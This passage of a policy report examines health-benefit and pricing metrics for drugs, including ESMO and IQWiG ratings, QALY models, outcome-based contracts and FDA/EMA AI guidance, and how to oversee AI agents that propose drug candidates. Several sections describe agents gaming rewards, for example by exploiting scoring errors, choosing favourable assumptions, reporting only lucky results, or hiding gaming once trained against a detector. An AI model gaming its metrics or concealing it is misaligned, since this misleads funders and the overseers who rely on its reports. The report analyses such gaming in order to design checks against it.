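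ESMO judges the hazard ratio by the favourable end of its 95% confidence interval, while IQWiG uses the unfavourable end. Suppose a drug raises median survival from 11 months to 14.1, with a hazard ratio of 0.78 and an interval from 0.62 to 0.98. ESMO would use 0.62 and award a 4, a substantial benefit. IQWiG would use 0.98 and call the effect on survival minor. A larger trial with the same average result might narrow the interval to 0.70–0.87. IQWiG would then raise its rating to considerable, but the drug would no longer qualify for ESMO's 4 by this route, even though the evidence had improved.

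ESMO's rule avoids penalising small trials of good drugs, and the three-month minimum limits the harm this rule can do. But the German rule is safer for a metric that a company or an agent will try to raise, because it rewards better evidence.

### How companies can raise the result

NICE and G-BA choose the comparison treatment, which prevents the easiest form of gaming, where a company compares its drug with a weak alternative. However, they usually choose it after the company has designed its trial. If the trial used a different comparison, analysts have to compare the drugs indirectly, for instance through each drug's results against placebo. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* found that 92% of company-funded analyses of this kind favoured the sponsor's drug, although their effect sizes were not significantly larger than those in other analyses.

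*Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* (Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of submissions from 21 countries that relied on single-arm trials. In 40% of these submissions, companies gave no outside comparison group, and in the rest they only described one, without a formal statistical test.

A company can also choose trial patients who are likely to do well. Trapani and colleagues note that people aged 70 or over make up more than 40% of cancer patients but are underrepresented in trials, and that trial patients tend to have fewer other illnesses. If frail patients stop the drug early because of side effects, the average gain in ordinary use will be smaller than in the trial.

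Even survival data can be misleading when a trial is small. Olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, lengthened median survival by 11.8 months in a Phase 2 trial, which was easily enough for an ESMO grade of 4. The Phase 3 trial found no improvement in survival, and the drug left the market in 2019 after earning more than $200 million.

Companies have the most freedom when they build the economic model themselves. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared 8,192 published analyses, 30% of them funded by industry. The cost per QALY was below $50,000 in 78% of the industry-funded analyses and 65% of the others. After adjustment for disease and study design, industry-funded analyses had 2.1 times the odds of a result below $50,000 and 3.3 times the odds of one below $150,000. Where the treatment was both better and more expensive, the cost per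 QALY was 33% lower with industry funding. A difference of that size would reduce a cost per QALY of £45,000 to about £30,000, enough to change a NICE decision.

Companies might fund studies of better products, or leave bad results unpublished. Xie and Zhou also couldn't check whether the comparison treatments were appropriate. But the difference was clear in model-based analyses and not statistically significant in analyses based directly on trial data, which suggests that the choice of assumptions matters.

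Canadian data rule out the explanation that companies study better drugs. Canada's assessment agency reworked the companies' models for non-cancer drugs it reviewed between 2018 and 2022. In the 67 cases with comparable figures, the agency's changes raised the median cost per QALY for the same drugs from about 139,000 Canadian dollars to 380,000. The agency typically asked for a price cut of 64%.

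The agency's figure isn't necessarily correct, since reviewers who expect a price negotiation have a reason to be cautious. Critics similarly say that ICER reports too early, relies on major assumptions and undervalues drugs, according to Ngo in *A Comparative Assessment of ICER-Sponsored Versus Pharma-Sponsored Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. Publishing the model is a sensible safeguard because it lets each side show how much the result depends on the other's assumptions.

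### The Health Impact Fund

The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis proposed the Health Impact Fund in 2008. Governments would put in about $6 billion a year. A company could register a new drug, sell it worldwide at roughly the cost of making it, and collect a share of the fund for ten years. That share would equal the drug's share of the QALYs that all registered drugs added over earlier treatment.

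Suppose that drugs A, B and C add 3 million, 2 million and 1 million QALYs in a year. Their makers would receive $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion. If A's maker inflated its figure to 6 million, it would receive $4 billion, and the other two companies would lose $1 billion between them. They would therefore have a strong reason to check A's data, which is an unusually good defence against gaming.

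The fund would also reward companies for reaching poor patients, whom high prices now exclude. Measuring the health gains would be the hard part. Assessors would need trial results, sales records and surveys of how patients use the drug, including in countries with few reliable health records. They would also have to separate the drug's effect from the effect of the clinics that provide it. Pogge and Hollis allowed roughly a tenth of the budget for running costs, including assessment. No government has financed the fund, so nobody knows whether assessors could measure health gains well enough to divide billions of dollars.

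### Outcome-based contracts

Under an outcome-based contract, the price depends on how patients do after treatment. Britain tried this with multiple sclerosis drugs that NICE had judged too expensive for their benefit. In 2002 the health service agreed to pay for them while researchers followed about 5,000 patients for ten years. The manufacturers would cut their prices if the drugs cost more than the target of £36,000 per QALY.

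The first results, published in 2009, showed patients deteriorating faster than predicted, but the scheme's scientific advisers thought it was too early to cut prices. Researchers later compared the patients with different records of untreated patients, and the final results were favourable. The change may well have been justified, because the original records were a poor match. Still, the payments depended on a comparison group that people could replace after seeing the data. By the time the answer was clear, newer drugs had also superseded some of the old ones.

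Gene therapies look better suited to such contracts because a single dose can cost millions. Zynteglo treats beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder that can require regular transfusions. Its maker proposed five annual payments totalling $2.1 million. ICER calculated that this price would be good value if the company refunded 80% of it whenever a patient still needed transfusions within five years. The health system would then pay an average of $1.93 million per patient if the treatment worked in 90% of patients, and $1.43 million if it worked in 60%.

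Most outcomes are harder to measure than transfusions, which are easy to count. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that few payers use outcomes-based contracts. Refunds are small compared with the price, and patients change insurers. Payers also say that manufacturers have cancelled contracts when a drug did badly in practice. The contracts would be most useful for rare diseases, where the evidence is weakest, but an insurer with two patients has little reason to negotiate one.

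A company could also raise its success rate by encouraging doctors to treat only the healthiest patients. The contract therefore has to cover everyone who receives the drug, and an independent registry should record the outcomes.

### ICER's 2026 pricing options

In their 2026 report for ICER, Kaltenboeck and colleagues separate how much a benefit would be worth from how likely patients are to get it. Economists can estimate the benefit's value in advance, even for a drug with accelerated approval, and the confirmatory trial then shows whether patients get the benefit.

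Under one proposal, payers would cover a drug whose benefit is uncertain only if its price is at or below the expected value of its outcomes, and would update the price as evidence arrives. Suppose that a drug has a 40% chance of adding two QALYs and no benefit otherwise, and that a payer values a QALY at $100,000. The price could be up to $80,000 at first. If a later trial confirmed the benefit, the price could rise to $200,000. The company would have a reason to exaggerate the 40%, so an independent body should set it, perhaps from the record of similar drugs.

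In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid penalise price rises above inflation, which would make the increase to $200,000 difficult. Another obstacle is that no central body assesses value for all payers.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest combining value-based prices with outcome-based contracts for the most uncertain treatments. A standard template and shared data collection would spare each insurer from negotiating alone. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, is testing this with gene therapies for sickle cell disease. They also suggest limiting what patients pay out of pocket for any drug with no alternative beyond supportive care. If the limit applied only to drugs with accelerated approval, companies would have a reason to delay full approval.

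### Subscriptions for antibiotics

A new antibiotic can be very valuable even when hardly anyone uses it, because doctors reserve it for infections that resist older drugs. Paying the company per dose gives it either too little income or a reason to encourage overuse.

In 2022, the NHS in England began paying a fixed annual fee for two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, regardless of how much hospitals used. Each contract was worth up to £10 million a year for up to ten years. NICE first estimated the QALYs each drug would add, including benefits that a normal appraisal leaves out, such as preventing the spread of infection and having a reserve in case resistance gets worse. The work was slow, and the estimates were very uncertain.

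The permanent scheme, which began in 2024 and covers the whole United Kingdom, uses points instead. Experts score each antibiotic on criteria such as the resistant bacteria it kills and its advantages over existing drugs, and the total score determines an annual fee of £5 million to £20 million. Extra sales earn the company nothing, so it has no reason to promote overuse. But it still has an incentive to design drugs around the criteria, which is acceptable only if the criteria reflect what patients need.

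Both drugs in the pilot were already on the market, so the pilot couldn't show whether subscriptions lead to new antibiotics. Britain is also a small part of the world market, so a company will probably need similar offers elsewhere before it changes its research plans.

### Delay, cost and oversight

| Measure | Delay | Main cost | Oversight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALY estimate | Months after the main trial; decades to check the forecast | Specialist modelling for each drug | Independent modelling, access to patient-level trial data, power to set the comparison |
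| German or French rating | Six months after launch in Germany | Detailed submission and review | Power to set the comparison, full trial reports, later reassessment |
| ESMO grade | Weeks after trial results appear | Low | Graders without industry ties, updates when new trials report |
| Health Impact Fund | Every year for ten years | About $6 billion a year, including assessment | Global surveys, audited sales, trial data |
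| Outcome-based contract | One to ten years after treatment | Following every patient | Independent registry, fixed comparison group, money held in reserve |
| Antibiotic subscription | Months for the score; years to see its effect on research | £5 million to £20 million a year per drug | Expert panel without industry ties, resistance data, checks on supply |

### Why these measures can't train an agent

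All of these measures need results from human trials, so, like approvals, they come too late to serve as a training reward. They are also scarce, since NICE recommends only about 70 treatments a year. Even if a developer collected every rating from every country, most would be for molecules chosen a decade earlier by people using other methods.

A developer could instead train an agent on *predicted* QALYs, using an economic model that produces an answer in seconds. That would bring back all the problems of a computed score. In the survival example, changing one assumption raised the gain from 0.43 to 1.08 QALYs for the same drug. An agent that could choose the assumptions would learn to raise its score this way. If people fixed the assumptions, the agent could still favour diseases where most of the predicted benefit falls after the trial ends and nobody can check it.

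Health-gain measures are more useful before a project starts. Trapani and colleagues note that assessors can help define the product a health system needs before anyone develops it. If the heart drug in the first example costs an extra £30,000 and the limit is £35,000 per QALY, the target would be a gain of at least 0.86 QALYs over the existing drug. A company could give its agent that target and the comparison treatment, and have people outside the project judge whether the trial plan could show such a gain.

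A company can also use these measures to test earlier metrics. Once enough of its drugs have ratings, it can check whether those with the best laboratory scores brought the largest added benefit. If they didn't, the company should change the score before training the next agent on it. One company may need decades to have enough rated drugs, so a public body would have to pool the records of many companies, including the laboratory scores of drugs that were never rated.

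## Combining metrics and assigning oversight

None of these metrics is both quick and hard to game, so a company or funder has to combine several and decide who checks each one. In the table below, the delay is counted from the start of a project, and the cost includes the experiments or trials needed to calculate the metric.

| Metric | Cheapest way to game it | Delay | Cost | Overseer it needs |
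|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Design molecules that exploit the program's errors | Seconds | Very low | A team that holds separate predictors and doesn't run the generator |
| Laboratory hit rate | Choose easy targets or submit near-copies | Weeks | Low | An outside laboratory that reports every submission |
| Findings reported by an agent | Run many tests and report the lucky ones | Hours to weeks | Low | Log reviewers and a laboratory that repeats a sample |
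| Candidates nominated | Relax the entry criteria | 1 to 2 years | Low | A public register of all candidates |
| Orphan designation | Divide a common disease into subgroups | 1 to 3 years | Low | A regulator that checks patient numbers |
| Phase 1 success rate | Imitate drugs already known to be safe | 4 years | High | A public register that keeps dropped drugs in the count |
| Probability forecasts | Forecast only predictable trials | 4 years or more | Low, beyond the trial itself | A body that keeps forecasts sealed |
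| Phase 2 efficacy against matched projects | Test only the likeliest successes | 6 years | High | A body that picks the matches before results exist |
| Surrogate endpoint | Choose a marker that the drug moves directly | 6 to 8 years | High | A regulator that enforces confirmatory trials |
| Approval count | Develop follow-on drugs and new uses of old ones | 10 years | Very high | An assessor of added benefit, as well as the regulator |
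| QALY gain or added-benefit rating | Use a weak comparison or a hopeful survival forecast | 10 years or more | Very high | An independent assessor with patient-level data |
| Outcome-based payment | Treat only the healthiest patients | 11 to 20 years | Very high | An independent patient registry |

A company can reasonably use the quick metrics near the top to guide an agent's search, as long as it bases decisions about money and human trials on the slower ones further down.

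### Rules for combining metrics

A company should judge an agent by a metric it did not train the agent on. In the earlier worked example, an agent searched 10,000 candidates, and a flaw in the score put about ten bad ones at the top. Suppose the company sends the top 30 to a second test that is no more accurate overall but makes unrelated errors. The chance that a bad candidate comes first on that test is less than 1%, so even a mediocre second test gives good protection. But if the company adds the second test to the training reward, the agent will find candidates that exploit both.

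Some checks should stay hidden for the same reason. A funder can announce that a drug must not bind to unrelated proteins without naming the 20 proteins it will test. Because a hidden check becomes less reliable with repeated use, the funder should limit the number of submissions and replace some of the proteins each round. It can then publish the replaced proteins so that developers can object to unfair tests.

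Whoever measures a result should have no stake in it. A laboratory that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to report results the developer will like, even if the two are formally independent. It is better for the funder to assign the laboratory and pay it the same fee whatever the result. The funder can also include a few molecules that it knows to be inactive, identified only by code numbers. If the laboratory reports that these are active, its other results are suspect too.

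Minimum conditions should come before any weighted score. Here are two invented candidates, scored from 0 to 100 on three properties:

| | Binding (weight 0.5) | Effect on scarring (weight 0.3) | Safety (weight 0.2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 70 | 60 | 70 | 67 |
| Candidate B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Candidate B wins, although it is probably too toxic to give to anyone and its perfect binding score may be an error in the docking program. A minimum safety score of 50 would eliminate B before the scores are added. A higher weight for safety would also fix this case, but if the binding score has no upper limit, a large enough error can outweigh any safety score. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

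Measurement error can let a candidate pass a minimum condition it should fail. If the safety measurement has a standard error of 10 points, a candidate whose true safety is 45 passes a minimum of 50 about 31% of the time, and with three attempts it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The funder should therefore average all the attempts or allow only one. Too many conditions will also reject good drugs. A good candidate that passes each test 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests, so it makes sense to reserve minimums for failures that no other strength can make up for, such as serious toxicity.

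Minimums and weights don't help with a property that nobody measured. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest and comes to believe that the rest doesn't exist. A funder can guard against this by listing the properties its score leaves out and asking a person to review those properties for each finalist.

A company should decide when to retire a metric before it starts using it. By the time a metric fails, managers have built budgets and reputations on it, and they will blame each bad result on luck. For example, a company could agree to drop a docking score if the laboratory confirms fewer than 15 of its top 30 molecules in each of two consecutive rounds. If the score's true confirmation rate is 60%, the company would drop it by chance only about 1% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 30%, the company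 would drop it about 97% of the time. Developers should keep any payments they earned under the old metric, or they won't trust the next one.

### A public funder and an antifibrotic agent

Antifibrotic drugs slow the scarring of organs such as the lungs. Suppose a government funder supports a company whose AI agent proposes such drugs. The funder pays for the human trials separately and has two ways to reward the company:

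- It can pay $1 million for every candidate the company nominates.
- It can pay up to $10 million per candidate in stages. The company gets 20% ($2 million) when an independent laboratory confirms in an assay that the candidate reduces scarring in human lung tissue, 30% ($3 million) if it shows efficacy in Phase 2, and 50% ($5 million) if it helps patients more than existing treatment does.

The company could do careful work on new mechanisms, pad its list of candidates with barely tested designs, or make near-copies of an approved drug. The figures below are invented, and the percentages are shares of all candidates the company submits.

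| Strategy | Cost per candidate | Passes the assay | Shows efficacy in Phase 2 | Beats existing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | $600,000 | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Padding | $50,000 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-copies | $100,000 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

We can calculate the company's average profit per candidate from these figures. The last column adds a condition, explained below, that each candidate must work on top of the approved drug.

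| Strategy | Payment per candidate | Staged payment | Staged payment with the added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | $400,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Padding | $950,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Near-copies | $900,000 | $2,200,000 | $0 |

Paying per candidate makes careful work the least profitable strategy. A company gaming the scheme would have its agent produce 100 designs with good computed scores, nominate them all and collect $100 million. The funder would learn they were worthless only after paying. Requiring each molecule to be new wouldn't help, because changing a few atoms makes a molecule new.

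Staged payment makes padding unprofitable, but it strongly rewards near-copies of existing drugs, which pass the assay and often succeed in Phase 2 because the original drug works. That they add nothing would not be apparent until the last stage, and by then the company has collected an average of $2.3 million for each.

The funder can fix this by comparing candidates with existing treatment at every stage. The laboratory would test each candidate in lung tissue already treated with the approved drug, and patients in the Phase 2 trial would keep taking that drug. A copy that acts on the same target should then add little. If 5% of near-copies still pass the assay by chance and none succeed in Phase 2, their average profit falls to zero.

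Padding could also become profitable again if AI makes designs cheaper. A design with a 2% chance of winning $2 million is worth $40,000 on average. If the agent can produce one for $10,000, the company makes an average of $30,000 on each, or $30 million on 1,000 of them. The funder could require each candidate to pass a second assay based on a different physical principle. If the two assays' errors are unrelated, only one padded design in 2,500 would pass both, so a padded design would be worth $800 on average. Limiting submissions would also help.

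The division into 20%, 30% and 50% assigns the largest payment to patient benefit, but most candidates never reach that stage. A careful company earns an average of $1.5 million per candidate, of which $1 million comes from the assay and only $200,000 from the final stage. The final payment is also about ten years away, so a company that discounts future income by 10% a year would value the $5 million at $1.9 million today. The assay therefore needs the most protection against gaming, although it has the smallest payment.

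In the two later stages, a company could still game the scheme by choosing a favorable outcome measure, patient group or comparison drug, or by leaving dropouts out of the results. An independent assessor should therefore make these choices before each trial, including how to count dropouts.

The funder could combine the payments with other tools. It could use a blind challenge to choose between agents before it signs a contract, and ask for a sealed forecast on each candidate before each trial. It could also spread the last payment over several years and tie it to patients' results, as in an outcome-based contract.

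This protection costs money. If every developer worked carefully, the funder would pay $25 million for each drug that beats existing treatment under payment per candidate, and $37.5 million under staged payment. A funder with one trusted partner might reasonably choose payment per candidate, but a funder with many applicants it can't tell apart would mostly be paying for padding under that scheme.

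### When gaming doesn't pay

Audits deter a company only if getting caught costs enough. Let *g* be the extra profit from gaming if nobody detects it, *L* the loss if somebody does, and *p* the probability of detection. On average, gaming does not pay when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

If *g* is $10 million and *p* is 0.2, the right-hand side is $8 million, so *L* must exceed $40 million. The required loss falls quickly as detection improves:

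| Probability of detection | Loss needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $190 million |
| 20% | More than $40 million |
| 50% | More than $10 million |
| 80% | More than $2.5 million |

To count as a loss, a penalty for cheating has to take away something the company already has or expects, such as a deposit, earlier payments or the right to apply again. Refusing to pay the company only denies it a gain. Cancelling later payments works well against a company with a promising drug but has no effect on one with near-copies, which never expected those payments.

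A start-up with $5 million can't lose $40 million, so to deter it from a $10 million gain, the funder would have to detect gaming more than two-thirds of the time. Better detection is usually more practical than bigger penalties. In the antifibrotic scheme, gaming the assay for one candidate is worth about $2 million. If repeat tests at another laboratory catch 60% of cases, a loss of just over $1.3 million is enough to deter gaming, and the funder could hold that amount as a deposit. Reviewing the agent's complete logs would raise the detection rate further.

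Large penalties are also dangerous when auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly accuse 1% of honest candidates and the penalty is $40 million, each honest candidate has an expected cost of $400,000, which is two-thirds of the cost of careful work in the example. The funder should therefore repeat the disputed experiment and hear an appeal before collecting any money.

This reasoning applies better to firms than to AI models. A firm can weigh a penalty before it acts, but training a model against a detector can teach it to hide its gaming rather than stop. The company that runs the agent should therefore bear the penalty.

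### What regulators require of AI in drug development

Companies must meet the usual legal standards for safety and efficacy whether or not they used AI. The rules written specifically for AI are mostly advisory.

The main American document is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guide to showing that a model's output is credible. It covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and has seven steps:

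1. State the question the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's role, including what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of being observed for 24 hours. The model has a lot of influence and a mistake could be fatal, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume. Mistakes could harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures a sample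 from every batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium.

For high-risk models, the FDA may ask for a long list of details, including the loss function, which is the formula that training tries to minimise. Reviewers could therefore examine the training metric and ask how a model might have exploited it.

The guide isn't binding, and it was still a draft in mid-2026. Its comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). Meanwhile, the FDA has had to judge AI evidence without a final guide. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In November 2026, the FDA called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority, although it now uses the term "super intelligence" because of an executive order (FDA, 2026).

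Staff changes may slow the work. BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the agency's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer left, as did Makary, the commissioner who had promoted AI. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as its contact at the FDA's drug centre, told the publication, "It's unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are."

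The FDA's drug centre plans more guidance, but for later stages of development. According to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026), the centre's non-binding list of 85 planned documents includes one on checking AI software for manufacturing and clinical studies. The FDA also has to choose its own success metrics. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics want specific metrics and goals for a proposed FDA pilot that would test whether AI improves early trials.

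In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, agreed on ten principles, published as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They call for validation in proportion to risk, metrics that suit the model's role, and tests of the whole system, including how people work with the AI. They also call for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation, which would be a natural time to retire a failing metric. But the principles fit on a few pages, set no thresholds and are not binding. The European Union's AI law adds little, because most uses of AI in developing medicines fall outside its requirements for high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

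The bill most likely to pass in the US Congress would renew the fees that companies pay the FDA to review drugs. The current law expires in September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) summarises what the FDA would promise in return for the fees from late 2027 to 2032, and lists no promise specific to AI. One proposal would give priority to companies' questions about the design of pivotal trials, which could help settle endpoints and comparisons before a trial starts.

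The renewal would also slightly weaken the incentive to seek approval for a rare disease first. A company that paid no application fee because its drug was for a rare disease would pay half the fee, a little over $2 million, when it first sought approval for a common one. That is far too little to influence the maker of a drug that earns billions.

A smaller bill, described in Ripon Advance's *McCaul, Kelly propose bipartisan AI for Kids with Cancer Act* (2026), would create a federal coordinator to speed up the use of AI in childhood cancer research. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then be in control, and Bilodeau (2026), in *5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress*, thinks AI regulation "may finally come into play". Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expects more oversight hearings and a firmer defence of the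 FDA's normal procedures.

### Metrics without an overseer

The FDA's draft doesn't cover AI used in drug discovery. It applies when a company uses a model's toxicity predictions to replace some animal tests, but not when an agent uses the same predictions to choose which molecules to make. The draft also excludes AI used for internal efficiency, such as writing a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

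No public body routinely checks the training rewards, computed scores and hit rates used in drug discovery, or the findings that AI agents report from early research. Nor does any routinely check candidate counts, development times or the label "AI-discovered". Securities regulators can punish a listed company that lies to investors, but a company that relaxes its criteria and nominates ten weak molecules can truthfully report ten candidates.

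This gap endangers patients less than it might seem to, because a bad molecule still has to get through animal tests and human trials. The larger harm is the money and years of work wasted on drugs that add nothing. Preventing that waste isn't the FDA's main job, and funders and investors are better placed to do it because they can make payment conditional on independent tests and access to logs.

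The gap may also narrow. Henderson points out that the EMA's framework does not exclude discovery and that the two agencies are moving closer together, and therefore advises companies not to assume their discovery tools will stay outside the rules.

### The cost of oversight

Critics can reasonably object that so much checking would delay useful drugs, and that sick people would suffer as a result. The checking would also favour large companies. An audit that costs $500,000 takes 10% of the budget of a start-up with $5 million, but only 0.1% of a $500 million programme. Large companies already employ people to deal with regulators, and they can afford to wait ten years for half of a payment. The rules on fees can also matter to a small company. Arnold & Porter note that the proposed renewal would limit the FDA's small-business waiver to companies based in the United States.

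The most useful checks come early, when they are quick and cheap. If an independent assay costs $100,000 per candidate, it pays for itself by preventing one failed $21 million Phase 2 trial for every 210 candidates tested. A funder can pay for the assay so that start-ups don't have to. Independent results also help small companies that do good work, because without them investors can compare only the companies' own claims, which large companies can publicise more widely.

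Oversight should also depend on what is at stake, as in the FDA's approach to model risk. An auditor is needed when a metric triggers a human trial or a $5 million payment, but not when a chemist uses a docking score to pick this week's experiments.

Business groups don't necessarily want lower standards either. *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners* (Delaney, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that drug development can become much more efficient without giving up the standards that earn public trust.

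The reply is weaker for the final stage. A trial that compares a new drug with existing treatment usually has to be larger than a placebo trial, because the difference between two working drugs is smaller. It may also take longer. The funder can pay for the trial and let small companies borrow against their later payments, but some good drugs will still reach patients later than under a looser standard. Where patients have no effective treatment, the funder could accept a comparison with supportive care.
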